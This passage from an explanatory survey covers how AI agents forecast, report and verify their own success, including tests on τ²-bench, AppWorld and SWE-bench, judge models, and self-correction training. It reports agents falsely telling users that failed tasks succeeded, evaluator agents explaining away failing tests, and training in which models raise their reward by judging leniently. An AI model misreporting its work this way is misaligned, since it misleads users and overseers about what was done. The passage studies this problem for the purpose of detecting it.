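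Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT's estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past results and uses it to convert each estimate into the success rate observed at that level. This reduced the average gap between estimates and success rates to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But the correction keeps the patches in the same order. Because the original estimates contain so little information, the corrected ones cluster near 35%, which is accurate on average but doesn't help an engineer decide which patches to read.

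A hostile review also cost more than an ordinary one ($0.52 compared with $0.23). A team that only wants a rough estimate of how many of its agent's patches are bad can get one for less money from its record of past tasks. A hostile review is worth the extra money if it finds a specific fault that somebody can check, like the dropped field in the OpenLibrary patch.

### Forecasts before and during the work

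In the table, all three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the patch existed than in an ordinary review afterwards, though none of these differences is significant by itself. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence and distracts it from how hard the task is. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the patch needed the exact name of an option inside Chromium and the agent had no outside reference in which to look it up. The finished patch failed, but its reviewer had judged that the logic "seems sound" and estimated an 82% chance of success.

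Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most models' predictions separated successes from failures better than chance, as measured by AUROC. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

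The same researchers then tested how models act when their forecasts affect their earnings. Each model received nine offers in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective after its early failures, was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth, and earned more.

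Sonnet already had some ability to tell which tasks it could do, and that ability had not improved. It had been useless while Sonnet accepted almost every offer. Likewise, an agent that submits every patch makes no use of any doubts it might express if asked.

The two studies found opposite trends in estimates made during a run. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, a separate agent estimated each run's chance of success when the run was a quarter, half and three quarters complete. Its average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 17%, below the actual success rate of 27%. The estimates fell slightly further on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed, so stopping runs when confidence dropped would have ended some that were going to succeed.

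Barkan and colleagues had agents working on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks estimate their own chance of success after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became both more confident and more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, and more slowly on tasks they would fail, but it eventually caught up. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

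The comparison is imperfect because the models and benchmarks differ. An outsider looking at half-finished work sees what is missing, while an agent that has just made several changes has a lot of recent progress in its context. Neither kind of observer reliably predicted failure.

### What agents tell the user

In most real uses, nobody asks the agent how likely it is to have succeeded, so the user has only its closing message to judge by. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared closing messages with outcomes in 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by models from eight families. A run failed if the final state of the environment did not match what the task required. Advani classified a failure as a false success if the agent used phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", and as an honest failure if it used phrases such as "I cannot"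 or transferred the user to a human.

The percentages that Advani stresses are shares of failures. The last column of the table converts them to shares of all runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

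A customer is more likely to want to know what share of success claims are false, which would be between 11% and 12% if every successful airline and retail run also ended with such a claim. The share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The labels are a good record of what the agent said. People who checked 200 of them by hand agreed with 91.5%. But the method doesn't check each claim against the database. An agent that changed a customer's flight and truthfully said so, but forgot the seat upgrade, would count as a false success, as would an agent that claimed to have issued a refund when it hadn't.

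In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and see its state, for instance by checking whether the phone has a connection. An agent may plausibly claim success less often when the customer can see that the problem remains, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis. The 3% is based on only 15 cases in one domain, and telecom troubleshooting also differs from refunds and bookings in other ways.

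In AppWorld, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so their reports can be counted without interpreting their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (76%). This count excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without writing a status, and two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents report success after failing.

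In a typical false success, the agent repeatedly read data, such as a list of past payments, and then declared the task complete without having changed anything. If the task required a payment, a program could catch this by checking whether the agent made any call that sends money. False claims were more common on easy tasks, where agents claimed success in 88% of the failed runs that had a reported status, than on the hardest ones, where they did so in 70%.

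### Claims checked by rerunning the work

A coding agent can produce a setup that looks complete but does nothing useful. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) tested agents on 35 pairs of a software analysis tool and an open-source project. The agent had to install the tool, which searched for bugs or mapped a program's structure, and run it on the project. A run counted as a success only if it produced results about that project, such as warnings that pointed to its files. A researcher reran each setup and compared the results with a reference prepared by hand.

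The table covers mini-SWE-agent, the simple command-line agent from the studies of test writing, and AnalysisAgent, which the researchers designed for this job.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent: reported | mini-SWE-agent: verified | AnalysisAgent: reported | AnalysisAgent: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% | 77% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% | 94% | 91% |
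| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 63% | 97% | 94% |

The reported rates are averages over three runs, but the researchers verified only one, so small differences between the columns could be noise. This doesn't affect the 100% figures, because mini-SWE-agent with those three models claimed success on every task in every run, including the verified one. Its claims were false 43% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91% of the time with GPT-5-nano.

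Many of these agents did part of the task but stopped too early. Some installed the tool and checked its version number. Others ran it on a toy example, or built the project but never analysed it. An agent can easily mistake a command that finishes without an error for a completed analysis.

In one run with Gemini, mini-SWE-agent made the opposite mistake and failed to recognise that it had succeeded. It correctly found three warnings in the project, but then misread an old message about cleaning up a container and concluded that its environment had broken.

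AnalysisAgent works in fixed stages and cannot stop until a judge accepts its evidence. The judge is a separate call to the same model. It receives the commands, recent output and location of the results, but not the agent's reasoning. In a single set of runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the judge lowered the number of tasks with verified success from 31 to 24.

The percentages imply that three false claims remained with the judge (34 claims, 31 verified) and three without it (27 claims, 24 verified). The judge therefore seems to have helped mostly by keeping the agent working until it had a result, rather than by catching false claims. Replacing it with a judge based on Gemini gave 28 verified successes, again with three false claims.

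### Not noticing a failure and not reporting it

An agent may claim success because it didn't notice that the work had failed, or because it noticed but didn't report the failure. Better checks would help in the first case. In the second, the problem is getting the agent to report what it already found.

An agent that skipped a check and an agent that concealed a failure can make the same false claim, so comparing the final message with the outcome cannot distinguish them. The rates reported by Advani and by Bouzenia and colleagues therefore don't show how often each occurs. Advani also read the written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking and found that the model tended to reason that an action should have worked, without looking at the database, and then tell the customer that it had. That looks more like a missing check than a concealed failure, although written reasoning is an incomplete record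 of how a model reached its answer.

The reviewers in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues are better evidence of an inability to detect failure. They had not done the work themselves, and they were asked directly to estimate the chance that it was correct. The simplest explanation for their high estimates on bad patches is that they couldn't tell the patches were bad. But the reviewers didn't see test results, so the experiments don't show what a working agent does after it has seen a test fail.

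The offers of paid work are the closest test of whether models' stated confidence matches what they expect. Failure cost a dollar, so a model that stated high confidence but expected to fail should have declined. The models' choices fitted their stated probabilities, allowing for some aversion to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made bad decisions because they overestimated their chances of success.

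In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the researchers asked the agent, after it had submitted a patch, how likely the patch was to be right. Its estimates generally separated successes from failures better than chance, but it had submitted the patches it doubted in the same way as the others. Asking for an estimate would have given the user a little information that the submission left out.

Records of tool output can show whether an individual report of success is true. In one web task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed each time, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The failed attempts were already in the agent's context, so no further check was needed to expose the false claim. In *VerifierBench*, by contrast, the eight agents noticed and reported that they had never seen a correct solution pass, which a system that recorded only "submitted" would have missed.

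A proper test would ask the agent, privately and just before its final message, to estimate its chance of success, then compare the estimate, the tool output and the message with the outcome. If the estimate is low and the message is confident, the failure is in the reporting.

### Judges that trust the agent's account

When an agent works on websites or a desktop, developers often have another model judge the record of the run. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 web runs that experts had labelled. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge accepted were failures. GPT-4o was the most precise, at 69.8%, and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. This second rate, called recall, corresponds to T in the earlier formulas.

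The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers had the opposite weakness. They recognised only 55.9% of the successes, though their precision was 83.8%. One required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the right park. Rules like these can make an agent's truthful report of success look false.

Many of the judges' mistakes came from believing the agent. In the run with the search filter, the judge repeated the agent's statement that it had applied the filter. Another user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal.

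Advani found the same weakness in customer service. Five judge models read a sample of 295 runs under several prompts, and the highest AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score when Advani removed the agent's closing message, but scored 0.58 with the message left in. Three of the judges rated failed runs that ended confidently as 27 to 36 points more likely to be complete than failed runs that ended with an admission of failure.

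The study's similar result for AppWorld, a best AUROC of 0.54 among the judges, is less informative than it looks because the sample contained only failures, half with a false claim and half with an honest one. A perfect judge of completion would answer "not completed" every time and score 0.5.

A simple classifier trained on labelled τ²-bench runs detected false successes much better than the judges did. If people could review only a tenth of the runs, using the classifier to pick them would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the runs it flagged were fine. The classifier relies on vocabulary, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks. It can help reviewers choose which runs to inspect, but an agent could not use it to prove that a refund went through.

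### Better use of the screenshots

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) developed the Universal Verifier, a judge that treats the agent's statements as claims to check. It first writes a list of requirements from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then scores every screenshot for its relevance to each requirement and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the verifier uses the screenshot rather than the agent's statement. In a separate pass, it checks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart.

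The table compares it with two older judging methods on 106 web runs labelled by outside annotators. The last column is the ratio T/F from the earlier formulas.

| Judging method | Model | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | T/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 12% | 60% | 1.5 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 18% | 28% | 2.9 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 12% | 40% | 2.2 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 29% | 26% | 2.7 |
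| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 31% | 8% | 8.6 |

With a newer model, the old methods accepted fewer failures but also rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier with the same model accepted far fewer failures (8%) but rejected nearly a third of the successes. It accepted only 1% of the failures on another set of 140 runs, but its developers had used that set to improve it, so the 8% figure is more reliable.

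The human labels aren't perfect either. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 17% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure, though they may sometimes have deferred to it. The researchers also reviewed 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench*'s experts had labelled successful and judged 8 of them failures. Some of these disagreements are about what the user wanted, and screenshots can't resolve them.

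### Giving the judge the final state

One remedy is to show the judge the final page of the run. Lù and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Its precision was 60.7% without the final page, 64.5% with a screenshot of it, 61.5% with a text outline of its elements, and 62.1% with both. The outline also raised recall from 73.9% to 86.1%. Precision rose only slightly, probably because the last page of a run often doesn't show whether an earlier step took effect.

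*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that explores the machine after the agent has stopped. The judge finds where the application keeps its data, lists the task's requirements, and checks them against files, database records and settings as well as the screen. The agent's own report can suggest where to look but never counts as proof. If the evidence doesn't settle a requirement, the judge abstains, and the paper counts the abstention as a rejection.

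The comparison below is with a judge that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. AndroidWorld tests agents on a phone, OSWorld on a desktop computer, and ScienceBoard in scientific software. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, ran both the agents and the judges.

| Environment | Judge | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 79% | 70% | 15% |
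| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 91% | 88% | 8% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 68% | 75% | 28% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 80% | 71% | 14% |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 43% | 60% | 25% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 77% | 60% | 5% |

The new judge accepted about half as many failures on the phone and desktop tasks and about a fifth as many on the scientific ones. The true figure for OSWorld is probably even lower, because the researchers say that about 18 of the judge's 28 false acceptances there were runs that the benchmark's checker had wrongly marked as failures.

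VeriCUA differs from the screenshot judge in several ways, but one experiment on AndroidWorld isolates the effect of reading stored data. When the researchers restricted VeriCUA to what was visible on the screen, its recall fell from 88% to 58%, and it still accepted 3 of the 41 failures. The stored data therefore mostly helped it confirm real successes. Because VeriCUA abstains when it lacks evidence, it reached a verdict on 45% of the runs with the screen alone, compared with 82% with the stored data.

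On the 155 tasks in *AJ-Bench* (2026), which cover search, data systems and graphical interfaces, judges that could act in the environment also did consistently better than judges that only read. Many tests of computer-use judges don't let the judge act. *CUARewardBench* (2025), for example, represents each state by a single screenshot, which it describes as current practice.

A judge with access to the machine can still miss failures. In another method tested, a model writes one checking script per task and runs it once. This method accepted 22% of the failures on ScienceBoard, because scripts written without first exploring an unfamiliar application could query the wrong location, where they rarely exposed a false claim of completion.

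Stronger models narrow the gap on recorded runs, where the machine is no longer available to inspect. *OSReward* (2026) provides 1,019 such runs, each labeled by three annotators, with senior reviewers settling disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8, reading each run once, judged 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 87.2% for VeriCUA with the smaller Gemini model. Both were right on only about 70% of the 284 hardest runs.

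Across the three live environments, Sun and colleagues report that VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of completion. In one such case, a user had asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Both the screenshot judge and the generated script accepted the run. VeriCUA read the phone's media store, counted the new files and rejected the run. A check like this took about 100 seconds, a short delay before an agent reports that a task is done.

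## Training experiments: can a model learn to check itself better?

Most of the self-critique experiments relied on prompts alone, so they can't show whether models could learn to revise well. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained Google's Gemini models to revise their own answers. The model solves a problem, reads an instruction saying there might be an error, and writes a second solution. An answer key or a set of tests grades the attempts during training, but the trained model revises without that help.

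Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of MATH problems at the first attempt and only 41.4% at the second.

### Why copying corrections fails

The researchers fine-tuned the model on revisions in which it had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Its accuracy still fell to 41.2% on the second attempt, probably because none of the examples showed it when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which both attempts were correct prevented most of the drop, but accuracy was then only 0.4 points higher on the second attempt than on the first.

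They also tried pairing wrong answers with separately sampled correct ones, which produced a gain of 1.8 points. When they added pairs of correct answers to this set, revision no longer fixed any wrong answers or broke any correct ones.

Imitation fails for two reasons. First, training changes the mistakes a model makes, so the model learns from examples of the original model's errors but has to correct different ones. As training continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the models learned to edit cautiously, often making no changes.

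### Rewarding the second attempt

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so it practises on its current mistakes. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. But when the researchers simply rewarded a correct second answer, both answers improved, and the second did not improve more than the first. A model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

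Their method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages.

1. Only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can improve only by changing how it revises.
2. Both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Repairing an answer earns α, breaking one costs α, and a trivial edit earns no bonus.

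The table gives percentages of all problems. For code, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval without showing it any tests.

| Task and training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, imitating pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
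| HumanEval, none | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, imitating pairs | 56.1 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

The 15.6-point improvement the paper reports on MATH is the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points and the original model's loss of 11.2. Most of it came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The harm rate fell from 30% of correct answers to 2%, while the recovery rate rose only from about 10% of wrong answers to 14.5%. On HumanEval, the recovery rate nearly doubled, from 17% to 32%, and the 12.2-point gain there is a net 20 of 164 programs.

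Part of SCoRe's final accuracy on MATH comes from better first answers. A model trained with reinforcement learning to answer only once scored 61.8%, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answer. Without the first stage, the gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

Revision also made better use of extra computation than voting alone. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, majority voting over independent solutions added 7.4 points, while using half the budget for revisions before voting added 10.5. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with untrained critics, voting had been the better use of the budget.

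### Training one model to solve and judge

SCoRe rewards a better second answer, so the model never has to state whether its first one was right. Other methods train that judgment directly. *FABSVer* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which a model solves a problem and then judges its own solution, and training combines rewards for solving and judging correctly.

If such a model improves, it may have become a better judge, a better solver or both. Chen, Wang and colleagues separated these effects by training three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, either only to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. The table shows the models' accuracy when judging another model's solutions and their average accuracy when solving problems from six benchmarks.

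| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training on judging improved judging in all three models. Training on solving did not improve judging in the two smaller models, but it helped the 7B model almost as much as direct training on judging did. The paper's conclusion that better solving doesn't bring better judging may therefore not hold for larger models.

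The models trained only to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, while writing between a quarter and three quarters as much text. To find out why, the researchers gave the 7B models partly finished solutions with deliberate mistakes. The model trained to judge recovered from them more often than the one trained to solve, so it seems to catch more errors while it works. Alternating between the two kinds of training produced the best solvers on average, 0.9 to 2.5 points ahead of training on solving alone.

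In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs and to compare pairs of them. They chose pairs because models tend to give everything a high score when they judge items one at a time. On one contest problem, the model gave 12 of its 16 programs a score of 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. Comparing pairs helps even without extra training. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of eight patches for each issue in SWE-bench Lite by reading them. Its choices solved 33.3% of issues when it compared patches in pairs and 28.3% when it scored them separately.

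During training, the model scored both programs in a pair, and tests determined which programs were correct. The model earned a reward only for scores close to the truth, so a noncommittal score earned nothing. For each problem, it wrote four programs and made four comparisons, while a baseline model wrote eight programs.

The jointly trained model's first programs were correct more often than the baseline's, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems and by 8.7 on CodeContests. It stayed ahead when both models used the same tournament to choose among 16 of their own programs. Its lead on one LiveCodeBench set was then 3.6 points, little more than before selection, so most of that lead seems to come from writing better programs rather than choosing better among them.

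The model also needed to practise judging programs from the current solver. When it practised on programs written before training instead, the final results were worse on all three benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues had found the same problem when self-correction training used old mistakes.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

All of these methods need correct answers or tests during training. If a model's own verdicts could replace them, the model could improve on tasks that have neither. Song and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own solutions, trained on the ones it accepted, and repeated the process.

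The gap between filtered and unfiltered solutions fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size of model. Accuracy rose at first, but for the two smaller models, part of the first round's improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format.

The solutions also became less varied. The chance of finding at least one correct solution rose for small sets of samples but fell for large ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely produced.

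Suppose 5% of a model's solutions to a problem are correct, and it accepts 40% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. If it learns to reproduce exactly the mix of solutions it accepted, the share of correct solutions falls to 2.6% after one round and 1.3% after two. Average accuracy on this problem drops by less than 4 points, but the chance of finding a correct solution in 32 attempts falls from 81% to 34%.

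Using the model's verdict directly as the reward can make training fail faster, because the model can raise its reward by judging more leniently. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), this kind of training lowered a model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-training with training on correct labels. In its puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model has to work out who is which. Google's Gemma 3 models wrote eight solutions to each training puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers discarded solutions with mixed verdicts and trained the model to prefer those it had mostly accepted to those it had mostly rejected. In a second version, the model revised rejected solutions until it accepted them,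 and learned from the before-and-after pairs.

The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third column uses the best acceptance threshold for each model.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
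| 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The 12B model came close to the result achieved with correct labels, while the 1B model gained almost nothing. In a sample of 100 answers, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. When the 1B model revised its answers, it made nearly as many wrong as it corrected, so its training pairs contained many errors.

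Learning on small puzzles only partly carried over to larger ones. The 4B model's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10% to 17.5% after one round of training on its own verdicts, and to about 20% after three. A final round with correct labels raised it to 25–30%, depending on how many rounds of self-training came first.

Self-training also made the 4B model a better judge. In a test on 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 52% of the correct ones and 42% of the wrong ones before training. After one round, it accepted 62% of the correct ones and 18% of the wrong ones, which raised the ratio T/F from 1.2 to 3.4. However, the sample was small and came from the training puzzles.

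As in the experiments by Song and colleagues, training did not enable the model to solve many new problems. After three rounds, the 4B model solved 44.1% of puzzles in one attempt, up from 31.0%, but the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78%. Self-training helped much less on ordinary mathematics problems, with a gain of 1.6 points on MATH-500, for example.

### Has verification become the harder task?

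For a coding agent, even the labels used in training may be wrong. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team argues that verifying solutions is now harder than generating them, because agents can easily produce sophisticated ones. Tests and model judges only approximate what the user wants. During training, a model may also learn to earn the reward without doing the task, so a fixed verifier becomes less reliable as the generator improves.

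The Qwen team evaluates verifiers on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Scalability means the verifier takes few enough resources to use throughout training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent its verdicts reflect. Robustness means its verdicts stay accurate on unusual solutions and as the generator gets stronger. According to the team, most verifiers have only two of these qualities. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the intent. Model judges are scalable and more faithful but easier to mislead. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

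One of the team's remedies was to check the tests before training. An agent explored each task's repository and judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Tasks that a model never solved were more often defective, so some only looked difficult. Training on the tasks that passed this review improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified.

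For projects written from scratch, where fixed tests cover too little, the team used an agent as the evaluator. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some fixed bugs before judging the project, or explained away failing tests. With better instructions, an evaluator running on Qwen-Plus picked the candidate with the best test score in 67% of tasks, up from 58%. Adding still more detail to the instructions lowered this to 60%.

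Claude Opus 4.7 was a better evaluator, choosing the best candidate on 70% of tasks. A rating of at least 8 out of 10 was meant to indicate a pass, but the projects it rated that highly averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests. Its ratings were useful for comparing projects, but a high rating was poor evidence that a project was finished.

The team also used an evaluator to select training data. A model that scored 11.4 before training reached 23.5 with about 9,000 selected examples and 21.6 with the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,000 examples gave 24.8, so selection mainly helped get more from a limited amount of training.

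These results show that verifiers are flawed and that better ones help, but they don't measure whether verification is harder than generation. A better generator also makes a fixed verifier's acceptances more trustworthy if the verifier's error rates stay the same. The strict judge from the earlier examples accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If the solver's success rate rises from 35% to 78%, the judge's false acceptance rate would have to rise to about 66% before its acceptances became less reliable than they were at the start. Li found that judges accepted failed patches from better agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often, which is a substantial increase but not enough to cancel the benefit of a better solver in this example.

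The team's claim is compatible with the complexity argument because the team is writing about what a user wants, while the complexity argument is about checking a solution against an exact condition. Suppose a user asks for a faster search page, and an agent speeds it up by storing old results. A program can easily check that the page loads within 200 milliseconds, but it can't check whether hour-old results are acceptable to the user unless somebody has specified how recent they must be.

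### Predicting whether a run will pass

Developers can also train a separate model on past runs to predict whether a new run will pass the tests. This model can pick the best of several attempts, or stop a run early if it seems likely to fail. But it learns from the habits of particular agents, which may not reliably predict whether a different agent will succeed.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing predictors on SWE-bench Verified with agents running on Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. OpenHands Critic scores unfinished runs, and SWE-RM scores complete ones. Each predictor chose one of eight attempts per issue. The table gives the percentage of issues solved, with a range for OpenHands Critic because the researchers tried it at four points during the runs.

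| Selection method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| OpenHands Critic | 57.8–60.4 | 63.4–64.6 |
| SWE-RM | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Perfect choice | 76.2 | 78.6 |

OpenHands Critic was about as good as choosing at random. SWE-RM recovered 17% of the possible improvement for Nemotron and 22% for Qwen, even though it had learned from a large mixture of runs by strong models.

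Yao and colleagues' own method, CER, has a model compare several unfinished attempts at the same issue, rather than training a predictor. The model writes criteria for that stage of the work, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug, and consults lessons from earlier issues where it ranked attempts badly. The agent then continues from the most promising attempts.

With CER, the agents solved up to 67.6% of issues with Nemotron and 71.4% with Qwen. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, because CER also selects which attempts to extend, which changes the solutions available. Lessons drawn from Qwen's runs improved Nemotron's results by 1 to 2 points. CER never used lessons from the issue it was working on, but it could use lessons from other issues in the same benchmark, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar project.
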